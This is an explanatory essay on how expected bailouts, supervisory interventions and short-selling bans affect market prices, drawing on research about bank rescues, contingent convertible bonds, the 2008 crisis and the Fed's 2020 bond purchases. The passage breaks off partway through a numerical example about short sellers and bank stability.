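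Officials look to prices for warnings. In a 2004 speech, Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, called asset prices a potentially valuable source of timely information about the economy. Citigroup's shares fell from $13.99 on 3 November 2008 to $3.77 on 21 November, and in the final week they fell much more than those of its peers. Bond and Goldstein (2015) note in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* that an official report on the bank's rescue drew attention to this fall.

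A bank's market price can be hard to interpret when traders expect the bank to receive official help. Suppose a supervisor wants to add 20 to the value of any bank worth less than 100, and traders know exactly what each bank is worth. They will pay for both the bank and the help they expect it to receive.

| Bank's value without help | Expected help | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 90 |
| 80 | 20 | 100 |
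| 90 | 20 | 110 |
| 99 | 20 | 119 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 110 | 0 | 110 |
| 130 | 0 | 130 |

A bank worth 90 and a bank worth 110 both trade at 110. The supervisor wants to help only the weaker one but cannot tell from the price which is which. Any price from 100 to just under 120 fits two banks whose values are 20 apart. A price below 100 still identifies a weak bank, and a price of 120 or more a healthy one. The supervisor therefore loses the information for the banks closest to the threshold, where the decision is hardest.

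The problem is worse if the supervisor knows only the price, because then no set of prices is consistent with what the supervisor wants to do. A supervisor who helps every bank trading at 110 will also help the healthy one, which is then worth 130 and can't trade at 110. If the supervisor helps no bank at that price, the weaker bank is worth only 90, but at 90 the supervisor would help, which makes the bank worth 110 again. Tossing a coin doesn't solve the problem, because two banks with the same chance of help still differ in value by 20.

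Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found the same circularity in monetary policy. A central bank that wants 2% inflation might change interest rates only when private forecasts differ from 2%. If this policy always worked, forecasters would always predict 2%. The central bank could then learn nothing from their forecasts about which interest rate was needed, and it could not keep inflation at 2%. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that strict targeting of private forecasts usually leaves no consistent outcome, and that looser rules based on forecasts can leave too many. In their view, a central bank can use private forecasts but must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy.

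The problem arises because the help raises the price. Suppose instead that the supervisor closes any bank worth less than 100, and that closure costs shareholders 20. A bank worth 99 then trades at 79 and a bank worth 101 trades at 101. No two banks with different values share a price, so the supervisor can infer each bank's value from its price.

Evidence from real banks fits the idea that expected help distorts prices. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) cites a finding by DeYoung and colleagues that the debt of weaker American banks rose in price when examiners gave the banks unexpectedly poor ratings. One explanation is that investors expected the supervisor to step in. Other studies found only a weak link between the price of a bank's debt and the bank's risk when government support was more likely.

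### How much the supervisor must already know

Bond, Goldstein and Prescott asked how good a supervisor's own information must be before market prices become useful. In their model, the supervisor sees the share price and has a private estimate of the bank's value, which may be wrong by up to a certain amount in either direction. In the example, the price of 110 means the bank is worth either 90 or 110. If the estimate may be wrong by up to 9, a bank worth 90 produces an estimate between 81 and 99, and a bank worth 110 produces one between 101 and 119, so the supervisor can always tell them apart.

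If the estimate may be wrong by up to 15, the two ranges overlap between 95 and 105. A supervisor with an estimate of 100 then can't tell which of the two banks it is dealing with, and the circularity returns. The maximum error must therefore be less than half the size of the help, which is 10 here. Even though the traders in the model know everything, a supervisor with a poor estimate can't use their knowledge. Cutting the number of bank examiners on the grounds that the market does their job could therefore make market prices useless as well.

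Bond and colleagues interpret the lack of a consistent price as a breakdown of trading. For some range of bank values, dealers would stop quoting prices because they would expect to lose money at any price.

A supervisor whose maximum error is just under 10 can also end up helping healthy banks because traders expect it to. Suppose traders think the supervisor will sometimes help banks worth slightly more than 100. Those banks' share prices rise and now match the prices of weak banks that are closer to them in value than the ones they matched before. This makes the healthy and weak banks harder to tell apart, so the supervisor does sometimes help a healthy one, as traders expected. Share prices can lead to too much help in this way because shareholders keep the gains when a bank does well but can't lose more than they invested. Debt prices can lead to too little help because lenders gain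 nothing extra once the bank is certain to repay them.

Bond and colleagues tested several remedies, and most of them work only for a supervisor who already knows a good deal:

| What the supervisor does | Maximum error just under 10 | Maximum error above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the share price | May help the right banks, or too many | No consistent price |
| Watches share and debt prices | Helps the right banks | No consistent price |
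| Publishes the private estimate before trading | Helps the right banks | No consistent price |
| Also watches a market in bets on whether it will act | Helps the right banks | Helps the right banks |

The bets in the last row pay 1 if the supervisor helps the bank and nothing otherwise. When a bank's shares trade at 110, a bet priced at 1 means that the bank is worth 90, and a bet priced at zero means that it is worth 110. But such a market can exist only if everybody can verify whether the supervisor acted, which is difficult when the supervisor helps by speaking privately to the bank's directors. Publishing estimates could also make them less accurate, because banks may be less open with a supervisor if they know it will publish what it learns.

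A supervisor could also promise in advance to follow a rule based only on the price. In the example, it could always help below a price of 100, never help above 101, and reduce the chance of help steadily in between. Banks with different values then have different prices. But a bank worth 90 gets help only about half the time, and a price change of a tenth of a point changes the chance of help by ten percentage points. Bond and colleagues proved that no rule of this kind can produce the outcome the supervisor wants for every bank. The range of bank values for which the rule gives the wrong outcome is always at least as wide as the size of the help. Such a rule does keep trading going when the supervisor's information is poor.

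### Whether traders still put what they know into the price

The traders in that model already know what each bank is worth. In reality each trader knows only a little, and a price becomes accurate only if traders are willing to bet on what they know. A 2011 draft of Bond and Goldstein's article examines this willingness in a model where traders dislike risk, each has a slightly different estimate of the bank's worth, and some trades happen for reasons unrelated to the bank.

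A trader who thinks a bank is undervalued may still hesitate to buy, because the estimate could be wrong. If the government has its own information and will help the bank when it is weaker than expected, the trader has less to lose and buys more, so the price reflects more of what traders know. Help that depends only on the price does not have this effect. Traders can already infer that help from the price, so it does not protect them from errors in their own estimates.

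The algebra of the model makes this precise. Let a be the share of the gap between a bank's condition and the government's target that the government closes on the basis of its own estimate. Let n be the variance of the error in that estimate, divided by the variance of what a trader still does not know about the bank. Compared with a market without intervention, the bank's condition affects the price, relative to random buying and selling, by a factor of

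(1 − a) / ((1 − a)² + a²n).

If n is 1, closing a tenth of the gap makes the price about 10% more informative, and closing three-tenths makes it about 21% more informative. Closing six-tenths makes it about 23% less informative, because traders then worry more about the government's mistakes than about the bank. A government that acts only on the price has an a of zero, so it doesn't make the price more informative. Bond and Goldstein concentrate on moderate help, and their simulations suggest that relying on the price makes it less accurate, at least for interventions up to the size at which a fully informed government would close 30% of the gap.

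A government providing moderate help should therefore give its own estimate slightly more weight, and the price slightly less, than will seem best at the time of the decision. It should still use the price, because an accurate price is only useful if it informs the decision. The government may find this hard to promise, because nobody else can see its estimate. Bond and Goldstein suggest appointing a policymaker who is overconfident about their own information. The mathematics supports only slight overconfidence, which ministers can't easily select for.

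The two papers give conflicting advice on openness. Publishing the supervisor's estimate of a bank helps the supervisor read the price if traders know everything. But it makes the price less informative if traders have to decide how much to bet, because they can then calculate the government's help in advance, and that help no longer protects them against their own errors. Publishing the government's goal, such as the threshold below which it will help, makes the price more informative because it removes a source of uncertainty without revealing what the government knows about the bank. A supervisor who follows both papers would announce the threshold, but would publish estimates of individual banks only if the main difficulty were reading the price.

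These effects reverse when the government closes weak banks instead of helping them. When the government acts on its own estimate, it then adds to traders' risk, so they bet less. The price becomes more informative if the government follows it more closely, which strengthens the case for fixed, market-based rules for closures but not for rescues.

Investors may also stop studying banks and study the government instead. In a model of China's financial markets, Brunnermeier and colleagues find that government trading can prevent a market breakdown but may lead investors to focus entirely on what the government will do next. Prices then become less volatile and less informative.

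### Bonds that convert when a share price falls

Some proposals would remove the supervisor's decision. A bank can issue contingent convertible bonds, which turn from debt into shares when the bank gets into trouble. The Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018) explains that these bonds are meant to provide capital when a bank finds it hardest to raise. If the bonds convert when the share price falls below a set level, the bank gets its capital as soon as investors expect trouble. But the share price will also reflect investors' expectations of conversion.

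If conversion benefits the existing shareholders, the bonds create the same circular problem as the supervisor who adds 20. If it harms them, more than one price may be consistent. Suppose the bonds convert at any price below 100, and existing shareholders then lose 20 because bondholders receive so many new shares. A bank worth 110 before any conversion trades at 110 if traders expect no conversion, and the bonds don't convert. If traders expect conversion, the bank trades at 90 and the bonds convert. Any bank worth between 100 and 120 has two possible prices, just as a peg in Obstfeld's model can either hold or collapse. A short seller who can push the price below 100 may therefore be able to cause the conversion and profit from it.

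Researchers can test these designs in laboratory markets, where they know what each bank is worth and can count the mistakes. Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2014), in *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market‐Price Triggers*, compared three arrangements. In the first, the bonds converted automatically at a fixed price. In the second, a regulator watched prices and decided whether to convert the bonds. In the third, the regulator could also see a market that predicted conversion. Prescott and a co-author report elsewhere that the experiments on the first two arrangements took place at Virginia Commonwealth University in 2010 and 2011, with 424 undergraduate volunteers.

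Both of those arrangements produced inefficient trading and wrong conversions, as the theory predicts. The prediction market, which in theory solves the problem completely, helped only somewhat. The theory assumes that traders price the shares and the bets correctly at the same time, which students in a laboratory may not manage. Professional traders might do better, but they would also have more to gain from manipulating a small prediction market.

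In a further experiment, Davis and Prescott (2017) compared conversion triggered by a fixed price with conversion decided by a regulator. When conversion harmed existing shareholders, the regulator made fewer mistakes. The advantage was greatest when the regulator had an incentive not to convert or had private information about the bank. This is probably because a regulator can refuse to convert a healthy bank whose shares have fallen only because traders expect a conversion. When conversion benefited shareholders, the fixed price led to fewer mistakes if the regulator had that incentive, had private information, or could delay.

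The result for private information appears to conflict with Bond and colleagues' model, which suggests that a well-informed regulator should do well in this case. The supervisor in their model combines the price and the private estimate perfectly, which people in the experiment may not have done. The participants were also students playing for small sums, so their behavior is weak evidence of how a real supervisor would act in a banking crisis. Even so, the experiment gives designers a reason to settle whether shareholders will gain or lose from a conversion before deciding who or what should trigger it.

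## Traders who bet on a rescue before it comes

Investors who expect official help will lend to weak borrowers on better terms, just as they will pay more for a weak bank's shares. Suppose a government sells a bond that promises $100 in a year, with a 20% chance that it will default and pay only $30. Leaving aside ordinary interest and any reward for bearing risk, the bond is worth

0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $30 = $86.

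If investors think that official lenders would pay bondholders in full in three out of four defaults, the bond is worth $96.50. A trader who bought at $86, before others began to expect a rescue, can sell at a 12% profit without waiting for a default or a rescue. Authorities sometimes deliberately stay vague about whether they will help, a policy known as constructive ambiguity, but investors can still price a rescue they think is 75% likely.

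The government now pays 3.6% to borrow instead of 16.3%, so it will probably borrow more. If its debt grows from $10 billion to $30 billion, a default without a rescue would cost bondholders $21 billion instead of $7 billion. Both the government and its lenders take more risk because they expect someone else to bear part of the loss, which economists call moral hazard.

The cost of a rescue also triples, so the larger debt makes a rescue harder to refuse only if the damage from a default more than triples. This could easily happen if the bondholders are banks, which might absorb a loss of $7 billion but fail after losing $21 billion.

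### Why banks gain by taking the same risk

Refusing a rescue is also harder if part of its cost is the same however many firms need it. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, build their argument on this fixed cost. A central bank that cuts interest rates or guarantees loans to save some banks also subsidises all other borrowers, including firms with bad projects. That waste isn't worth accepting to save one bank, but it may be when all of them need saving.

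Their model works as follows. A bank with its own funds of A can build up assets of

A / (1 − π − αρ + (1 − α)x),

where π is the safe income per dollar of assets, α is the probability that there is no crisis, ρ is the part of each dollar's return that lenders can claim, and x is the cash per dollar that the bank keeps for a crisis. In a crisis each dollar of assets needs another dollar of funding. Lenders will advance only ρ, because that is all they can get back.

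Suppose there are ten banks with $10 billion each, and let π be 0.1, α 0.8 and ρ 0.6. A cautious bank keeps 40 cents of cash per dollar to fill the gap in a crisis, which limits its assets to $20 billion. A bank that keeps no cash can have $23.8 billion, but it loses them all in a crisis unless the central bank subsidises its borrowing. The table gives the assets that each kind of bank keeps on average:

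| | If the central bank refuses help in a crisis | If it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious bank | $20.0 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Bank with no cash | $19.0 billion | $23.8 billion |

A bank should therefore gamble only if it expects help, and help depends on what the other banks have done. Suppose each dollar of assets saved costs the public 40 cents in subsidy and is worth 50 cents to the banks' owners, borrowers and workers, and the waste from cheap credit is $12 billion. If all ten banks have gambled, saving them brings a net gain of $23.8 billion before the waste is subtracted, which is more than the waste, so the central bank helps. If only one has gambled, that gain is at most $2.4 billion, which is less than the waste, so the central bank lets it fail.

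Both outcomes are consistent with what the banks expect. If they all expect a refusal, they keep cash and need no help. If they all expect help, they keep no cash and get it. Risk-taking is a strategic complement, as selling was for the two traders facing a central bank with reserves of 10. The banks are better off when they gamble, but the public is worse off.

Farhi and Tirole then let each bank choose when it is likely to get into trouble. Banks in the model prefer to get into trouble together, because a bank is saved only if it fails with the rest. This reverses standard investment theory, which values an asset that does well when everything else does badly. Banks may even hold less cash when they expect a crisis to hit more of them, since a wider crisis makes a rescue more likely. Some banks may gamble because they have misjudged the risk, which gives the others a reason to join them.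 The same reasoning would apply to AI companies that had all borrowed against the same forecast of demand and then asked for public support.

Breaking up large banks would achieve nothing in this model, because a hundred small banks that gamble together put the same assets at risk as ten large ones. Subsidising cash would make the problem worse, because banks would use the subsidy to grow. Farhi and Tirole recommend requiring every bank to hold enough cash to survive a crisis, which is 40 cents per dollar in the example. The central bank then has no reason to help, and nobody can profit by expecting it to.

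Banks took similar risks before 2008. Many sponsored off-balance-sheet vehicles that funded long-term assets with commercial paper, short-term debt that on average fell due in under a month. In January 2007 such paper amounted to 77% of equity at Citibank and 201% at ABN Amro. These figures are consistent with the theory, but also with bankers simply expecting house prices to keep rising.

### Bond prices after the refusal to rescue Russia

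Investors who bought Russian government bonds because they believed official lenders would prevent a default lost that bet in August 1998. It is hard to say how many bought for this reason, because the high interest would also have attracted people who thought a default unlikely. Researchers have instead studied what happened to other countries' bonds after investors saw lenders refuse a rescue.

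Dell'Ariccia, Schnabel and Zettelmeyer (2006), in *How Do Official Bailouts Affect the Risk of Investing in Emerging Markets?*, examined bond spreads, the extra interest that riskier governments pay. Investors who expect a rescue have little reason to distinguish between safe and risky borrowers. A refusal to rescue a government should make investors more careful, so the spreads of safe and risky borrowers should move further apart.

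Suppose two countries have yearly default risks of 2% and 10%, and lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default. With no hope of rescue, the spreads needed to cover expected losses are 1.2 and 6 percentage points. If investors think a rescue is 75% likely, the spreads are 0.3 and 1.5 points. If the refusal in Russia cuts that probability to 25%, they rise to 0.9 and 4.5 points, and the gap between the countries triples.

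Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found strong evidence that spreads moved apart. They consider this consistent with moral hazard among investors, at least before 1998, but fear after Russia's default could also explain it. The default caused large losses around the world and nearly brought down the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. If frightened investors had demanded three times as much compensation for the same risk, the spreads in the example would also have risen from 0.3 and 1.5 points to 0.9 and 4.5.

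Investors may also have believed that official loans prevented crises. If so, the refusal would have made defaults more likely everywhere and widened the spreads, even if nobody had lent recklessly. An earlier study by Lane and Phillips gives another reason for caution. It looked at many events that might have changed expectations of official lending and found that bond spreads did not react to most of them, though the Russian default was an exception.

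### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the summer of 2008

Investors in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the American mortgage companies whose bonds Russia and China were selling in 2008, had been counting on a rescue for decades. *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Frame, Fuster and colleagues, 2015) cites estimates that this belief cut the companies' borrowing costs by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. The law also let them hold as little as 45 cents of capital for every $100 of mortgages they guaranteed for outside investors. Those guarantees grew from $20 billion in 1981 to $3.4 trillion in 2007.

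By then it would have been dangerous to let the companies default. Banks, insurers and foreign central banks owned their bonds, and many borrowers used the bonds as security for short-term loans. The belief in a guarantee had helped the companies grow so large that the government would have to honour it. But the expected rescue was only one cause of their size. The mortgage market as a whole had also grown, bank capital rules favoured the companies' securities, and Congress wanted them to finance more housing.

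In July 2008 Henry Paulson asked Congress for unlimited authority to invest in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. He told senators that if people know you have a bazooka, "you may not have to take it out". Congress granted the authority at the end of the month, and the government used it on 7 September.

The threat was not enough partly because the companies were probably insolvent. In June their combined capital was about 1% of the mortgage risk they carried. Freddie Mac's capital was negative excluding tax credits that it could use only after returning to profit. A promise to lend can reassure people who fear a shortage of cash, as the European Central Bank's promise did in 2012, but it can't undo losses on bad mortgages.

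The authority made lenders safer, but it gave shareholders an extra reason to sell, because a government investment could wipe them out. Under the September agreements, the Treasury promised to cover any shortfall in the companies' capital. In return, it received preferred shares that ranked ahead of all existing shares, and the right to buy 79.9% of the common stock. The common shares, which had fallen from $25–30 in April to below $10 by mid-July, soon fell below $1. Somebody who had paid $10 in July, hoping for a rescue, lost more than 90%.

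Lenders won the same bet, because the companies kept paying their bondholders, including holders of subordinated debt, who would normally have taken losses right after the shareholders. On the first trading day after the announcement, the extra interest on Fannie Mae's five-year debt over Treasury bonds fell by about 0.3 percentage points, which gave existing holders a gain of roughly 1.3%. Frame and colleagues think it might have been better to let the subordinated lenders lose money, to warn people who lend to similar firms.

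Some investors kept betting on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shares. Fortune (2015) describes shareholders who had watched the rescued banks recover and expected the same for the two companies. In 2012, the government changed the terms to take all the companies' profits. By the end of 2014, the companies had drawn $187 billion from the Treasury and paid it about $225 billion. Frame and colleagues argue that these payments did not settle the debt, because a private investor would have charged far more for taking such a risk.

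### What crash insurance implies about a guarantee for banks

In *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016) tried to measure how much investors thought a rescue of the whole banking sector was worth. Using daily American option prices from January 2003 to June 2009, they compared the cost of insuring bank shares against a crash with a put option on each bank and with a single put on an index of the whole sector. A government guarantee for the sector makes the index put cheaper, because the government will limit the fall in the index. It lowers the price of puts on individual banks less, since any one bank may still do badly.

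Take two banks whose shares are worth $50 each, with puts at $40 on each bank and a put at $80 on the pair:

| | Bank A after a crash | Bank B after a crash | The two separate puts pay | The put on the pair pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | $10 | $30 | $40 | $40 |
| Government keeps the pair at $80 | $30 | $50 | $10 | $0 |

The two kinds of insurance pay the same in this crash if there is no guarantee. A guarantee makes the separate puts pay more, so a gap opens between the two prices. For American financial firms, the gap never exceeded 3.3 cents per dollar insured between 2003 and the start of the crisis, but it reached 12.4 cents in March 2009. This is surprising because bank shares were moving together more closely than before, which should have brought the two prices closer.

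General fear can't explain this result, though it might explain the Russian one. Frightened investors pay more for protection against a crash of the whole sector, which would have raised the price of the index put and narrowed the gap. Technology shares fell by 82% between 2000 and 2002, almost as far as financial shares did later, but nobody expected the government to rescue them. The gap for technology was no larger than a standard pricing model predicts.

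Kelly and colleagues estimate that investors priced options as if the government would not let the financial index fall by more than 36%. This perceived guarantee made insurance against a sector crash 73% cheaper and was worth an average of $282 billion to shareholders, about 16% of the sector's market value. They call these figures coarse. Their 2011 draft attributed up to half of the sector's value to the guarantee, so the estimate depends heavily on the model.

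The gap also widened by 0.75 cents on average in the five days after seven announcements that made a rescue of shareholders more likely, and narrowed by 0.89 cents after seven that made one less likely. The first group includes Paulson's request of July 2008, and the second includes the takeover of Fannie and Freddie because, although it was a rescue, shareholders lost almost everything. Investors reacted most negatively on 14 October 2008, when the Treasury said it would put up to $250 billion into banks in exchange for preferred stock, which diluted existing shareholders.

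Option prices are therefore good evidence that investors expected a rescue and cared about its terms, but they do not show whether banks took more risk because of the expected rescue.

### Promises to help only if things get worse

Investors can also bid up prices today because they expect the authority to provide more help if the crisis deepens. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds, and their market value rose by between $500 billion and $1 trillion. The Fed eventually bought less than $15 billion worth. *Whatever It Takes?* (Haddad, Moreira and Muir, 2025) attributes the difference to investors' belief that the Fed would have done more if conditions had worsened.

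They compared the prices of options on corporate bond funds before and after the announcement. The options cover a range of possible prices three months ahead, so together they imply how likely investors thought each price was. Suppose that investors saw a 10% chance of a price below 70 before the announcement, and a 10% chance of one below 94.5 afterwards. If the policy keeps bad outcomes in the same order, it must have raised what would have been a price of 70 to 94.5, an increase of 35%.

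By one estimate, investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise bond prices by 35% if bonds would otherwise have lost 30%, but by only 1% if they would have gained 10% anyway. In their 2023 draft, Haddad and colleagues attribute at least half of the recovery to the additional help investors expected in bad outcomes. If each dollar of purchases always had the same effect on prices, investors must have expected the Federal Reserve to buy about 30 times as much after a 30% fall as it actually bought.

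Anyone who divides the rise in prices by the $15 billion of purchases will therefore greatly overestimate the effect of buying bonds. The next announcement may raise prices less than expected, because they already reflect the promise. Haddad and colleagues found the same pattern, with varying strength, in asset purchases by the Bank of Japan and the European Central Bank and in the American bank rescue of 2008.

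### Does an expected rescue encourage risk or prevent a run?

Lenders who expect a rescue have no reason to rush to withdraw their money from a sound bank, so the expectation can save the bank. Farhi and Tirole conclude that the public does best when banks expect no help, but they leave out this benefit because the banks in their model get into trouble through a shock, not a panic.

Higher bond prices and cheaper crash insurance are consistent with both effects, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart:

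| What to measure | If the expected rescue mainly encourages risk | If it mainly prevents runs |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' choices in good times | Those likely to be rescued buy worse assets, and the same ones as each other | Their assets are no worse than those of similar firms |
| Prices when hope of a rescue fades | They fall most for borrowers with bad assets | They fall below what the assets later pay, even at sound firms |
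| Cost to the authority | It bears large losses | It gets its money back or never spends it |

The amount of short-term debt is an imperfect measure of recklessness, because firms that no longer fear a run can safely borrow more for short periods. The cost to the authority can also mislead, because a reckless firm may be lucky and need no rescue.

There is evidence both that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac took excessive risk and that rescuing them helped. They had little capital and needed $187 billion. But mortgage rates fell by about 0.4 percentage points within a week of the takeover, and Frame and colleagues argue that a default could have led to runs on other institutions that held their bonds.

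The evidence from March 2020 is stronger for the prevention of runs. Haddad and colleagues used options on Treasury bonds and on insurance against corporate default to estimate what corporate bonds should have been worth. Bonds can trade well below that value when many holders need cash at once. The Federal Reserve's announcement worked almost entirely by making very large gaps less likely, rather than by changing expected defaults or interest rates.

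A promise that stops a panic can still encourage risk years later. Corporate bond prices remained less sensitive to bad news after the Federal Reserve stopped buying the bonds, which suggests investors expect it to step in again. Haddad and colleagues warn that this could lead companies and investors to take more risk. Researchers could test this by looking at how much companies have borrowed since 2020 and what they borrowed it for. They could then compare companies whose bonds investors think the Federal Reserve is more likely to buy in the next crisis with those whose bonds they think it is less likely to buy.

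## Bans on short selling and trading halts

Regulators can also try to stop a fall in prices by banning some sales. In September 2008 the US Securities and Exchange Commission banned most short sales of financial companies' shares. The ban did not cover thousands of other companies' shares, so researchers had a comparison group, which they rarely have when studying crisis policy.

### The American ban of 2008

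The SEC announced the ban on the evening of Thursday 18 September, three days after Lehman Brothers failed. It argued that short selling was pushing down financial shares for reasons unrelated to their true value. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, said the ban would "restore equilibrium to markets". *Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) describes how hastily the SEC acted. The order named 797 companies and took effect at once. It was due to last ten business days, but the SEC extended it until Congress had passed the bank rescue, and it ended on the night of 8 October.

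An earlier ban had shown the danger of including market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy from and sell to other traders. In September 1931, after Britain left the gold standard, the New York Stock Exchange forbade all short sales. Buyers realised that few people could sell to them and drove prices up. In 2008 the SEC therefore exempted registered market makers from its ban. Three days into the ban it added that they could not sell short if they knew that this would help a customer bet against a company the ban covered. Boehmer and colleagues point out that this gave market makers a good reason not to ask customers whether they were making such a bet.

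The SEC also let the stock exchanges decide which companies the ban would cover. The exchanges added financial firms the SEC had overlooked, and industrial companies with large finance arms, such as General Electric and General Motors. The lists eventually included 931 securities. Eight companies asked to be removed, including some brokers and asset managers who earned part of their income from short selling and may have worried about looking hypocritical.

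### Trading costs rose, but prices gained little

Boehmer and colleagues paired 727 banned companies with companies that the ban never covered. Each pair had the same stock exchange, similar size and similar trading volume, and either both or neither had listed options. For pair i on day t they estimated

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + βDᵢₜ + θXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ,

where Y is the difference between the two companies in, say, trading costs. D is 1 while the ban applies and 0 otherwise, X holds other differences such as size and volume, and α is the pair's usual difference. The effect of the ban is β, the change in the gap between the two companies while one of them was under the ban.

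They measure trading costs by the effective spread, which is roughly what it costs to buy a share and sell it again immediately. If P is the price of a trade and M is the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, the effective spread is 2|P − M| / M.

| | Outside the ban | During the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Short sales as a share of trading, largest banned companies | 28.2% | 6.6% |
| Short sales as a share of trading, smallest banned companies | 12.7% | 10.5% |
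| Effective spread, largest banned companies | 0.29% | 0.76% |
| Effective spread, companies matched with them | 0.23% | 0.30% |

Short selling fell by about 77% in the largest quarter of companies covered by the ban. An investor who bought and resold $10,000 of their shares paid $76 in trading costs, up from $29. Costs also rose by $7 at matched companies outside the ban, so the ban accounts for about $40 of the increase, or $35 after adjusting for other differences. Costs did not change reliably for the smallest companies, which had little short selling before the ban.

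Boehmer and colleagues attribute the higher costs to the loss of informal market makers, trading firms that post offers by computer without registering as market makers. The ban stopped these firms from selling shares they did not own, and the registered firms that faced less competition seem to have earned more per trade. The evidence is indirect. If the explanation is right, trading costs should have risen most for companies whose shares traded heavily on BATS, an exchange popular with computerised traders, but outside the smallest quarter of companies they rose no more than at other companies.

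The turmoil of those weeks could have raised trading costs for financial companies' shares even without the ban. But costs for the largest banned companies began to fall in the first week after the ban ended, when there was less news about banks. When Boehmer and colleagues compared banned and unbanned companies in the same industry, the increase was only 0.10 percentage points and barely significant. That comparison had only 62 pairs because the ban covered every company in most financial industries.

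The effect on share prices is harder to isolate. On 19 September, shares of the companies on the original list rose by 6.7% on average, and those of the matched companies by 3.5%. But on the same day Henry Paulson announced the Troubled Asset Relief Program, a plan to buy bad assets from banks, which would have raised bank shares even without the ban.

If the ban raised prices by keeping pessimists out of the market, prices should have fallen when short selling resumed on 9 October, whereas the effect of a rescue should have lasted. Prices did not fall back, and by the end of 2008 the companies covered by the ban had outperformed the matched ones by about 30%. The covered companies were worth $3.4 trillion, so this is about $1 trillion, which Boehmer and colleagues consider a reasonable estimate of what government support was worth to shareholders. The figure is rough, because most of the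 matched companies were in other industries and the recession may have hurt them more.

The 62 companies in the sample that joined the list later provide a cleaner test, because most were not banks and had less to gain from the rescue. Their shares did no better than those of matched companies on 19 September, did not jump when they joined the list, and lagged throughout the ban. However, a company that asks for protection from short sellers reveals that it is worried, and this bad news could have hidden a small benefit from the ban. The results are therefore strong evidence against a large boost to prices, but only weak evidence against a small one.

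### What other countries found

The American ban set off "worldwide herding by regulators", according to a VoxEU column by the economists Alessandro Beber and Marco Pagano. Some countries banned only naked short sales, in which the seller has not borrowed the shares in time to deliver them, while others also banned covered sales, in which the seller has borrowed them in time. Japan and Australia restricted short sales of all shares, many European countries applied their bans only to shares of financial companies, and Sweden and Finland had no ban. *Short-Selling Bans around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2009) compares 16,491 shares in 30 countries. By October 2008, bans covered more than 30% of those shares.

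Beber and Pagano also found higher trading costs. In the 12 countries whose bans applied only to financial companies, bid-ask spreads were 2.4 percentage points wider under naked bans and 2.8 points wider under covered bans. These figures fell to 0.2 and 0.5 points when they controlled for daily changes that affected the whole market, so most of the widening would have happened without the bans. Spreads were narrower where short sellers had to disclose their positions, perhaps because they traded less aggressively when others could see those positions.

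Bans also made prices slower to reflect news, particularly bad news. If a price already reflects all the news, its next move is unpredictable. Returns passed a test of this unpredictability in 53% of cases for shares without a ban and 39% for shares under one. Banning short selling therefore makes share prices a worse guide to which banks are in trouble.

Shares under a short-selling ban outperformed others only in the United States. Elsewhere, bans on covered short selling had no clear effect on prices, and bans on naked short selling were associated with lower returns when Beber and Pagano matched similar shares. The difference suggests that the American gains came from the bank rescue.

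Regulators may impose bans when they expect trouble, which would make bans look harmful even if they were not. Beber and Pagano tried to correct for this by predicting which governments would impose a ban from earlier signs of stress in each country's banks. They still found higher trading costs under bans and no detectable effect on prices, but their method worked less well for prices.

A ban on short selling may fail to support prices because it drives away buyers too. *What does academic research say about short-selling bans?* (Alderighi and Gurrola-Perez, 2020) describes a study in which Ian Marsh and Richard Payne found that the British ban hurt both sides of the market equally and left the balance between buying and selling almost unchanged. Alderighi and Gurrola-Perez wrote their review for the World Federation of Exchanges, whose members earn money from trading, but they draw mostly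 on academic studies.

Cox later changed his mind about the ban. On 31 December 2008 he told Reuters that, in hindsight, "on balance the commission would not do it again", because the costs appeared to outweigh the benefits.

### Did traders find another way to sell?

A trader who could not sell a bank's shares short could buy a put option on them instead. The exemption for market makers allowed the dealer who sold the option to hedge by selling some of the bank's shares short, so the trader's bet could still put selling pressure on the shares.

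These hedges would appear in the data as short sales by market makers. All short sales made up only 6.6% of trading in the largest companies covered by the ban, and some of those sales just supplied shares to buyers. Boehmer and colleagues therefore conclude that few traders took this route. Robert Battalio and Paul Schultz found that the volume of trading in options on financial shares hardly changed, which supports that conclusion. They also found that these options became more expensive to trade, which may have put people off.

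The calculation would miss bets that dealers hedged in some other way, and it cannot detect traders who moved to other companies. Short sales in the matched companies rose from an average of 18.4% of trading before the ban to 30.4% on 19 September. Traders may have used these companies as substitutes for banks, or sold early because they expected regulators to extend the ban. But options and futures also expired that day, which always causes unusual trading. Short sales averaged 17% of trading over the whole ban, so there was no lasting move into these shares.

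Being able to trade elsewhere may matter even if few people do it. Beber and Pagano found that bans widened spreads three to four times as much for shares without listed options as for shares with them. But companies with listed options tend to be larger, and Beber and Pagano also found that bans did less damage to large companies.

A ban on short selling does not stop people who already own shares from selling them. Alderighi and Gurrola-Perez cite research by Andriy Shkilko and colleagues on sudden price falls that later reversed, in which ordinary sellers pushed prices down considerably more than short sellers did.

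### When short sellers can break a sound bank

The best argument for a ban applies to banks, because their lenders watch share prices. Britain's regulator feared in 2008 that falling share prices would make it harder for banks to borrow, which would justify further falls. *Short-selling bans and bank stability* (Beber, Fabbri and colleagues, 2018) describes a model by Markus Brunnermeier and Martin Oehmke in which short sellers exploit this link. Short-term lenders in the model limit a bank's debt relative to the value of its shares, so short sellers who temporarily push down the share price can force the bank to sell long-term assets cheaply to repay its lenders.

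Suppose that lenders will lend a bank at most 12 times the market value of its shares, and that assets sold in a hurry fetch 75 cents per dollar of their true value. Short sellers push the share price down by 30%, selling evenly as it falls.

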